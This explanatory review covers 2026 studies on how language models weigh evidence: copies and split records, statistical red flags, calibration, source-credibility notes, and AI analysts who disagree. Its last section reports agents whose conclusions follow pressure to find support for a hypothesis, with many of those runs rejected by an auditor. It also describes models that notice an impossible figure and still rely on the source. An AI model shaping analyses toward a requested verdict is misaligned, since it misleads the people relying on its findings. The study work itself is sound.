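Search systems often give a model several copies of a story, or several passages from one page, without marking them as such. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of copies on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the effect of dividing passages on the four smallest. It used real disputed questions and evidence from existing collections of arguments and web pages.

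In the copying test, Liu and colleagues first showed models one text on one side of a question and two on the other, then showed the single text four times. An ideal reasoner wouldn't change its answer, but the models moved towards the copied side by 9 to 52 points. Replacing the copies with four different texts often made little difference. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B moved 41.8 points for four copies and 44.1 for four different texts. The difference was larger for Mistral-7B, which moved 49.0 and 60.9 points.

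Labelling the copies and telling the models to count each source once reduced the effect by 11 points at most, and sometimes increased it. Zhang and colleagues' rule helped much more with track record, but they tested larger models on a different task, so we can't tell from these results which kind of instruction works better.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only how they were divided into records. They presented four 40-word passages from one document as either one record or four. Splitting the document raised support for its side by 10 to 33 points. Merging four passages from separate sources into one record lowered support for that side by 9 to 32 points. Developers make the same choice, usually for technical reasons, when they decide how to cut long pages into passages for a search system. A long industry report cut into four pieces could then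 count for more than a short independent study.

Splitting a document also adds headers and labels to the prompt. When Liu and colleagues kept those identical, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. Twelve of the 16 effects were still clearly above zero, so the boundaries themselves seem to matter, though less than the first figures suggest.

A further test imitated a marketing campaign with four texts in different genres that restated the same three facts about an invented product. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one raised support by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. When the four texts were independent, dividing them raised Qwen3-8B's support by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order, so no fixed correction could remove the effect.

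### Telling a copy from a confirmation

Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by origin before the model sees them, keeping the different details within each group but limiting the group's total weight. This requires knowing where the records came from. In the marketing test, software that looks for matching words treated every rewritten text as a separate source. A program that compares meanings grouped them all correctly, but the texts came from deliberately simple templates.

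Telling copies from independent reports is harder with real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that programs of this kind rate independent reports of an event as nearly as similar to the original article as rewrites of that article. Merging all similar reports would therefore discard the confirmations that journalists look for when they require two independent sources.

Liu and colleagues also prove that text alone can't always show whether two sources are independent. Two newspapers might print the same sentence about a sweetener because each called a rival of the same laboratory, or because one copied the other. A program that reads only the wording can't tell these cases apart. It would need other information, such as publication times, credits to a news agency or the newspapers' accounts of their reporting.

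Telling a model to be suspicious of all agreement isn't safe either. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives models reports with four levels of dependence and calculates the exact ideal probability for each, which shows whether a model that obeys a rule about counting also gets closer to the right answer. The study finds that an instruction can make models give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. The same problem arose when Schuster and colleagues trained a model to discount repetition.

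A source and the model reading it can also be prone to the same mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they were already likely to give. Three AI agents built on the same model may therefore persuade a fourth of a mistake they all tend to make, and their agreement can look like three separate confirmations.

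### How much evidence stands behind a belief

A source that was right in 7 of 8 cases and one that was right in 70 of 80 have the same success rate, but a new mistake should reduce trust in the first much more. If every level of accuracy seemed equally likely before either record was known, the mistake lowers the first source's estimated accuracy from 80% to 73% and the second's from 87% to 86%.

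Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models keep track of this difference, using coin tosses. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next toss should change the first estimate far more. Li and colleagues gave models a set of tosses, added new ones and measured how far the estimate moved. The weight of the old evidence, in tosses, is

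number of new tosses × (influence of the old tosses / influence of the new tosses)

An ideal reasoner gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64, whether the text lists each one or only gives the totals. Suppose half of the 64 were heads and 12 of the next 16 are heads. The ideal estimate rises from 50% to 55%. A model that treats the 64 tosses as 20 would go to 61%, and one that treats them as 151 would go to only 52%.

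Those two weights are real results. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when written out and 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. For the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses had a weight of 9 when Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and 25 when they asked for the chance of heads on the next one, although the two questions have the same ideal answer.

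They also replaced the tosses with a source that stated the chance of heads, and described its past reports as accurate 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal reasoner would give the weaker source less influence from the start and abandon it sooner if new tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both, and its initial discount was small. On a scale where 1 is full reliance, it relied on the stronger source at 0.99 and the weaker one at 0.82. If 55% means that the source is right that often and uninformative the rest of the time, the second figure should have been 0.55.

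Reasoning before answering largely solved the problem with coin tosses. Three Qwen models wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and answered from the sum, so they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether the tosses were summarized or written out. When a model miscounted, it answered from the wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the written-out tosses. GPT-6 Sol had followed the better track record in every one of Zhang and colleagues' swaps, so a model can use track records consistently and still misjudge how much evidence a summary contains.

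## Research methods and statistics as signals of credibility

Most figures come with an account of how somebody produced them. Readers take a sample size or a confidence interval as a sign of care, usually with reason, since people who report one have probably done some analysis. But anyone can make up a confidence interval, and some intervals can't be right. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect such intervals.

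### One analyst against three other sources

Each test was a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates and somebody asked the model for a single best number. In the investment version, a team wanted to know what share of a company's customers stayed with it. A senior partner, a bank and a business customer said 45%, 48% and 45%, while the team's own analyst said 75%. The other versions were about the return on an advertising campaign and how common a disease was in a county.

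The analyst's message took one of six forms:

- a bare estimate
- a sensible method, without statistics on the result
- the same method with valid statistics
- the same method with impossible statistics
- technical jargon describing an unsuitable method, with or without statistics

Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. They measured reliance on the analyst as

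(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

In the example, the other sources average 46%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that answers 75% scores 1, and one that answers 60% scores 14/29, or about 0.48.

### An interval that can't be right

In the impossible version, the analyst has data on 2,400 customer accounts and reports 75% retention with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is

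√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it should be about 3.5 points wide, running from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, which is nearly 60 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

The other two flaws take more knowledge to spot. The advertising analyst compares sales regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. But there are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, when the highest published values are about 0.87. Pradhan and Goley call this impossible too, but their upper limit depends on estimates of measurement noise, so "implausible" seems safer.

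### The same claim, alone and in the thread

Models can often appraise methods when asked. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models which methodological factors affected the strength of papers on microbes and cancer. The models named many of the points experts had named but omitted some.

Pradhan and Goley showed six models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw. The models identified the narrow interval in 95% to 100% of reviews and the p-value in at most 23%. Five models identified the correlation in at least 75% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 identified it in 20%.

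In the thread, a sensible method moved the models most of the way from the other sources' estimate to the analyst's. Valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that extra movement, though they would have produced none in an ideal reader. Jargon about an unsuitable method had little effect, so technical language alone didn't persuade the models.

The 74% is an average over three settings that differ a lot. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' combined influence. The investment results were:

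| Model | Method only (%) | With valid statistics (%) | With impossible statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35 | 65 | 51 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 |

Here, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 correctly gave the impossible interval almost no credit. In the other two settings, all six models gave the analyst at least as much influence when the figures were impossible as when they were valid. The advertising result mostly shows that the models didn't know the statistics, since they rarely found the flaw even when reviewing the claim alone. The disease setting is the best evidence that models fail to use what they know. Five models usually caught the impossible correlation when reviewing that claim alone, yet gave the analyst more influence with it than with a realistic one.

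Asking the models directly which source they found most credible also produced mixed results. In the investment setting, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only the method, 98% with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one. For Haiku, the figures were 51%, 92% and 76%. Compared with the method-only message, the message with the impossible interval made Opus less likely to choose the analyst and Haiku more likely.

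### Doubts that don't change the answer

A second model classified the reasoning traces by whether they questioned the impossible figure and whether they still endorsed the analyst. These are the results for the Claude models in the investment setting:

| Model | Finds the flaw when reviewing the claim alone (%) | Questions it in the thread (%) | Endorses the analyst after questioning it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
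| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 15.4 | 65 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 29.4 | 48 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23.7 | 77 |

Qwen3 questioned the interval in 16.3% of traces and OLMo in 12.4%. In the other settings, no model questioned the figure in more than 6.3% of traces, and those that did usually endorsed the analyst anyway. The main exception was OLMo in the disease setting, at 32%. GPT-5.4's reasoning wasn't available. The rates are approximate, because the classifier and a human agreed only moderately on which traces questioned the figure (kappa of 0.46 on 100 traces).

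Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable. The analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and the senior partner offered only a personal impression, so the analyst might still be the best source if the interval was just mistyped. In Pollock's terms, the interval undercuts the analyst's estimate without rebutting it. A sensible reader would rely on the estimate about as much as on one given without statistics, or less if fraud seemed likely.

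In one of the less excusable traces, Opus suspected that the 0.97 correlation might reflect overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to its data that it predicts new cases badly. Opus then cited the same correlation as a reason to rely on the source.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found a related failure in simple arithmetic. When a problem contained no prices, a model replied that it couldn't calculate a dollar total. When the question supplied an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42 without comment. That would be fine if the question meant "suppose the price is $3", but with some reading passages, models also attributed the invented figure to the passage.

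Pradhan and Goley also varied whether the thread disclosed conflicts of interest. Disclosure changed the reliance index by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for replacing a bare estimate with a method and valid statistics. This is only weak evidence that models ignore bias, because some of the disclosures read like recommendations. For example, the disease analyst's disclosure could mention that the same forecasting model had predicted a spring surge before official surveillance caught it.

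### Looking inside the models

Pradhan and Goley trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect properties of the analyst's message from the internal activity of Qwen3 and OLMo. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to separate suitable from unsuitable methods in one setting also worked in the others, with average scores of 0.83 for Qwen3 and 0.92 for OLMo. Probes for valid and impossible figures scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's claim without the rest of the thread, the scores for figures rose to 0.87 and 0.88, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that the thread suppresses the signal.

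The evidence for suppression is weaker than the higher scores suggest. Those scores count a probe that is always wrong as perfect, because reversing its answers would make it right. Without the reversal, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.46, so the models don't seem to have a general signal that a figure is invalid, even when they read the claim alone. In the investment thread, OLMo's activity still distinguished the two intervals almost perfectly, though the probe may just have recognised the digits.

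A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it, which causal tracing can test. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the analyst's method and statistics, restored it one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original estimate came back. The recovery was nearly the same for valid and impossible figures. The analyst's wording had a large effect when every other source disagreed with the analyst, but almost none when most sources agreed.

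These tests covered Qwen3 in all three settings and OLMo in one. They skipped the reasoning stage and tracked only the first digit of the estimate, so they can't show what happens while a model reasons. But switching reasoning off in four models left the main behavioural pattern in place, which suggests that much of the problem arises before the reasoning stage.

### Asking models to check

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the models' instructions. Telling models to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically had little effect. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced Opus's reliance on the analyst by 0.24 when the figures were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid. In the other five models, reliance changed by nearly the same amount in both cases.

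The last addition was a checklist. It asked whether the reported precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits, and whether the method suited the study. Adding the reported changes to the starting values gives these reliance scores:

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
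| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible figures in all six models, and in GPT-5.4 the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28. It also lowered trust in valid figures in Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, which is a drawback, especially for Sonnet. Pradhan and Goley conclude from this that prompting produces blanket scepticism, but "blanket" is too strong because the gap widened. A more serious problem is that the checklist named the kinds of error the researchers had planted, and users seldom know in advance what to look for.

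An alternative they didn't test would be to review each source in a separate request and pass the findings to the model that writes the answer. The reviewer would have to name specific flaws, because these models criticised valid claims every time.

### Weighing real results

A model should also adjust its confidence by the right amount when the statistics are sound. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, EDB-Bio. It has 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, all with known outcomes. The hypotheses concern whether a drug changes a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell, whether cancer cells need a gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant affects a trait.

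For each hypothesis, the model receives up to 16 published results, which experts have graded by relevance, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of colorectal cancer cells. Two results showed the drug raising the gene's activity in other cancer cells, and the rest showed no clear effect. A model trained by Igoe and colleagues gave a probability of 20%, and the hypothesis was false.

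The Brier score measures the error in such forecasts as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. The belumosudil forecast has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, and random guessing scores 0.5. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that assigns 20% to every true hypothesis and 10% to every false one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but if half the hypotheses are true, its Brier score is (0.64 + 0.01)/2, or 0.325. Its calibration is poor because the hypotheses it assigns a 20% probability are always true.

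| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses much better than chance but had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%. Opus beat the constant forecast only on genetic variants, where it scored 0.202. The models scored poorly mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low. Rescaling these probabilities with a formula fitted to other hypotheses with known outcomes removed much of the error.

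Some of this may result from the benchmark's design. Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses true, but only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data show a significant effect. A result that should raise a 9% chance to 20% would raise a 50% chance to 72%. A model whose estimates reflected how rare such effects are would therefore look far too cautious on this test. Telling models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking, so base rates are probably not the whole explanation.

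### Too much weight on each new result

Another finding concerns how models change their probabilities rather than the probabilities they start with, so base rates can't explain it. Each revision implies a likelihood ratio. Going from 50% to 80%, for example, implies a ratio of 4. Igoe and colleagues compared these ratios with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and summarised the comparison as a slope, β. The revisions are the right size on average when β is 1, and too large when it is below 1.

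Every model scored below 1, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3 without reasoning scored lowest, at 0.13, which means that a result it treats as multiplying the odds by 10 should multiply them by only about 1.35. For models that write their forecasts as text, random variation in the stated probabilities makes this overreaction look somewhat worse than it is.

Other experiments also found that models give new evidence too much weight. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models overreacted as evidence arrived over several turns and gave more extreme probabilities than a Bayesian calculation would. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models overwrote most of their initial belief at the first step. In Li and colleagues' coin-toss tests, many models gave old tosses too little weight. A chatbot with this tendency would change its answer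 about aspartame too much after reading one new study.

Models also misjudged how relevant the evidence was. On the drug hypotheses, Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of a drug's effect across the genome than to measurements of the gene in question. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that some such disagreements between the models and the experts may come from errors in the experts' ranking.

### Training on a proper scoring rule

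A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their true belief. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes a hypothesis has probability q and states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. Simply penalising the distance between forecast and outcome would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

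Igoe and colleagues used strictly proper scoring rules to train versions of Qwen3-30B, which they call Ibis0. The version that writes a probability without reasoning first had a Brier score of 0.193 and an AUROC of 0.773. Its β of 0.89 was the only one statistically compatible with 1. Another version, which outputs a single number instead of text, did better on both measures, at 0.177 and 0.820, but its β was only 0.41. A model can therefore forecast well overall and still give individual results the wrong weight.

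The model's gains in calibration carried over to new subjects more than its gains in knowledge did. When the researchers left one of the three subjects out of training, the model kept 58% to 86% of the calibration gain on that subject but almost none of the gain in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may have carried over partly because half the hypotheses were true in every subject. Some test results had appeared as evidence during training, including 53% of those on genetic variants, but removing them barely changed the scores.

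Better probabilities didn't automatically lead to better decisions. When asked directly which experiment to look at next, Ibis0 chose no better than other models. But when a separate procedure used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate how much each experiment was expected to reveal, the procedure's first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model's.

### False rigour and real evidence

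Pradhan and Goley tested whether models are swayed by figures that should carry no weight, while Igoe and colleagues tested how much weight models give to genuine results. Doing well on one test wouldn't guarantee doing well on the other. A model that rejected every impossible interval could still give too much weight to a sound one, and a model whose forecasts on EDB-Bio were perfectly calibrated might never have been shown a fabricated result.

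Pradhan and Goley also tested older models (the Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5.4) than Igoe and colleagues, who queried Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. Companies have released stronger models since. Newer models may be better at spotting impossible figures, so Pradhan and Goley's rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

Ordinary training may not fix the problem with false rigour. Pradhan and Goley followed OLMo through four stages of training. The gap between its reliance on suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between its reliance on valid and impossible figures grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The researchers suggest that models learn little about invalid statistics because published figures are nearly always consistent, and that training may need examples with false premises. A proper scoring rule could reward a model for discounting such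 examples only if the training data included them, and EDB-Bio's results all come from real studies.

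## Experiments with real documents and data

Most of the experiments described so far used invented sources or planted errors, so the researchers knew what an ideal answer would be. Real web pages that disagree also differ in length, tone, date and detail, which makes it hard to tell what affected a model's answer. Researchers have dealt with this mainly by editing the pages or using claims that fact-checkers have settled.

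### Editing web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used "is aspartame linked to cancer" as their main example. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on subjects from oncology to web design, searched Google for pages on both sides, and took the most relevant passage from each page. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without web addresses or dates, and had it answer from the text alone. They paired each passage with at least five from the other side, in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. The set for Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

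In four of the five models, all but GPT-4, passages that were closer in meaning to the question won much more often. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference in any model. Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding an opening line to state that the passage was about the question raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, had little effect or lowered the win rate.

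They conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance. The opening line supports this, because it adds no evidence. The references are weaker support. A language model had added them to finished passages, so they didn't show that the claims were better founded, and a model that ignored them may have been right.

The aspartame example shows that real pages are hard to sort into two sides. The "no" passage is a Reuters story reporting that IARC would list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", followed by objections from the sweetener and drinks industries. Both passages describe a large observational study, apparently the same one, so the model was partly choosing between two accounts of the same evidence.

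The five models are now several generations old. GPT-4, the strongest of them, was the only exception on similarity, so the finding may not hold for its successors. Later studies, including Liu and colleagues' work on copied and divided records, have reused the questions to test other things.

Newer systems can also fail to open the pages they need to evaluate. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search-augmented models often answer from the short extracts on a results page. These answers were more likely to be out of date and to contain unfaithful citations. Giving the relevant evidence directly to the models reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

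### How the search is worded

Wan and colleagues searched twice for each question, once with a statement such as "Aspartame is safe" and once with its opposite, "Aspartame is harmful". The two searches returned many of the same pages, and searching for "Aspartame is safe" also returned pages arguing that it is unsafe. This is mildly reassuring for someone who types a leading question. But they don't report how large the overlap was, and they kept up to 20 results per search. A system that keeps only five could get quite different evidence if the wording changes the order of the results.

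Neutral wording doesn't guarantee search results from both sides either. For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 conference paper, Ge, Wu and colleagues turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into neutral questions and collected the first ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for only 611 claims (about 19%). Many of the other claims may be uncontroversial, but a system can't determine from one-sided results whether a claim is undisputed or the search missed opposing views.

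Neither study compared a model's answers to the same question after differently worded searches, so they don't show how much the wording of a search affects the final answer. Wording can also matter after the search, since Wan and colleagues chose the passage from each page that best matched the question, as many retrieval systems do. A page that echoes the user's phrasing is therefore more likely to reach the model and, at least with the older models, more likely to determine the answer.

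### Telling models about their sources

Ge and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT from the 611 claims. In one example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on terrorism, while the BBC reported his denial. Human annotators confirmed that the pages conflicted for 287 of the claims.

Fact-checkers had found 236 of those 287 claims false, so a model that always answers "no" would be right 82% of the time. The macro-F1 score is more informative. For each answer, "yes" or "no", it combines precision P (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall R (how many of the claims with that answer it gets right):

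F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Always answering "no" scores only about 45 out of 100.

The models answered from the five highest-ranked paragraphs for each claim. Ge and colleagues tried adding information from Media Bias/Fact Check at different stages. These are the macro-F1 scores on the 287 claims:

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
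| Direct answer, low-credibility sources removed | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Direct answer, credibility added to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Direct answer, notes on each source | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Reasoning before answering | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning before answering, notes on each source | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Notes beside each paragraph helped by less than 5 points in every case. The set has only 51 true claims, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Ge and colleagues describe a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1 on the full 611 claims, but their detailed results show a gain of about 3 points over direct answers.

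Ranking the paragraphs by credibility made every model worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible outlet may not have the most useful evidence on a particular claim. A BBC profile of Pogba's career, for example, could displace the report of his denial. Removing sources can also remove the evidence a model needs to recognise a false report. Notes leave the evidence in place and let the model consider each source together with what it reports.

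People may need such notes too, since the annotators trusted about 70% of the misleading outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. But when four researchers judged a sample of 20 claims, they were correct about half the time, with or without the notes.

CONFACT tests whether models can recognise claims that fact-checkers have settled. Such claims are easier to score than a dispute like the one over aspartame, where there may be no single correct answer even if a model relies on all the right sources.

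### Judging each document before answering

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models to assess the documents themselves. The current version of their method has three steps:

1. For each document, the model writes whether it supports an answer, partially supports one or is irrelevant. It also writes a key fact and a label for the quality of the source.
2. It classifies the documents as a whole: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research, outdated information, or misinformation.
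3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses because the evidence is insufficient.

The classification determines how the model should answer. The model should present conflicting opinions neutrally but correct misinformation. The two WHO-linked verdicts on aspartame would probably count as complementary, since one concerns hazard and the other risk.

The test set includes 137 of Wan and colleagues' questions, with newly retrieved pages. The pages counted as conflicting opinions or research for only 73 of these questions. For 53, more than a third, the pages counted as complementary, meaning that they fitted together, which a forced "yes" or "no" would have hidden.

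Mishra and colleagues trained four open models on 862 examples, with document labels from a panel of language models. In a check of 100 documents, the panel agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92. The test set had 736 new examples, including 128 in which the documents didn't contain enough evidence and the model should refuse. The researchers tested each model with prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words. The table shows F1 scores for refusing and the share of responses that gave the target answer, before and after training:

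| Model | Refusal F1, long prompt | Target answer, long prompt | Target answer, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.911 | 0.561 → 0.687 | 0.757 → 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 → 0.905 | 0.733 → 0.749 | 0.773 → 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 → 0.926 | 0.634 → 0.727 | 0.710 → 0.714 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.352 → 0.826 | 0.563 → 0.644 | 0.700 → 0.627 |

The training made the models much better at deciding when to refuse, but it didn't consistently help them reach the target answer. With the short prompt, three of the four models gave that answer less often after training.

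With the short prompt, the score for claims that were both supported and cited also rose after training, from at most 0.11 to at least 0.79. The untrained models had little chance of scoring well, because the short prompt doesn't ask for citations. With the long prompt, which does, the score for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.851 to 0.812 after training.

Much of the improvement in refusals didn't require the written assessments. Under the short prompt, training Llama only on final answers raised its refusal F1 from 0.015 to 0.796. Training it on the assessments as well raised the score to 0.934, but the outputs were about ten times as long.

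The assessments seem to affect the answers. When Mishra and colleagues gave the trained models correct notes on each document, the score for supported and cited claims rose by 0.047 on average, but the models' decisions about whether to answer barely changed.

### A fixed list of credible sources

The long prompt includes a list for labelling sources as high or low credibility. High-credibility sources are government and university sites, WHO and other international organisations, peer-reviewed journals, reputable encyclopedias, and major outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and the *Wall Street Journal*. Low-credibility sources are blogs, unverified forums, marketing pages, social media and miscellaneous sites. When several sources support the same fact, the model should cite the high-credibility ones first.

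Such a list can settle a dispute in advance. If a statistician uses a blog to point out a mistake in a government report, the list gives the report the high label and the blog the low one, although the dispute is about whether the report is right. Like Google's preference for "authoritative sources", the list doesn't help a model choose between IARC and JECFA. It would also give the high label to the Ramazzini Institute's studies in peer-reviewed journals, despite both panels' objections to the studies' methods.

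The prompt reduces this problem by instructing the model to judge each document only by its text, so a blog can still count as supporting an answer. Mishra and colleagues also say that the label isn't a credibility ranking of publishers, but this is hard to reconcile with the prompt, which names particular publishers as high-credibility and tells the model to prefer them.

None of their four measures scores the labels, so the results don't show whether the list helps. The training examples contain the labels, so a trained model may keep applying them under the 40-word prompt, which doesn't mention the list. Someone who disagreed with the list might then have to retrain the model. With Ge and colleagues' method, they could correct the note on a single outlet instead.

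### One dataset, many analysts

An AI system that analyses data also has to select its evidence. IARC and JECFA disagreed about whether diet drink consumption was a good proxy for aspartame intake. An analyst studying the same question would have to decide whether to use that proxy, which participants to exclude, what else to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

Human analysts who make such choices often reach different conclusions. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

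Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with AI agents, using the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate but left the other choices to the agents. Four models carried out 4,946 analyses under five sets of instructions, ranging from sceptical of the hypothesis to determined to find support for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the analysts, then audited every run and passed 67%.

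Even the analyses that passed gave estimates ranging from negative to positive on the survey question, which was whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more TV news. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods, and ways of calculating standard errors and combining election years.

Some of the variation is random. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models produced different output when researchers repeated a task with the same settings. Human analysts also disagree. On the soccer question, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) classified 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses as concluding "yes". The agents' conclusions formed two clusters, a moderate "yes" and a weak "no", while the human conclusions were spread more evenly. But the soccer study is famous, and in Bertran and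 colleagues' pilot runs some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced much of the spread in AI agents' estimates to single choices of method. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that follows the S&P 500 and asked how six features of the market had changed. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points.

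That disagreement is about what "volume" means. If the price rises, the dollar value of trades can grow while the number of shares traded stays the same. A reader who saw only one agent's figure might take it for the answer to a purely factual question.

No single choice was decisive for the market efficiency question, where the most important one explained only 17% of the variance. But agents' estimates still differed depending on whether they kept or ignored the sign of a correlation, with a median of +1.6% a year in one group and −0.6% in the other.

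Gao and Xiao also tried to get the agents to agree more closely. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because they imitated those reports. Their later agreement is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is right, just as news stories copied from one another are not independent confirmation.

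### Instructions that change the verdict

Bertran and colleagues found that the instructions given to AI agents could change their conclusions. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents pushed hard to find support than among agents told to be sceptical. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference. The auditor rejected more than half the runs in the two support-seeking conditions, compared with 21% to 23% in the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

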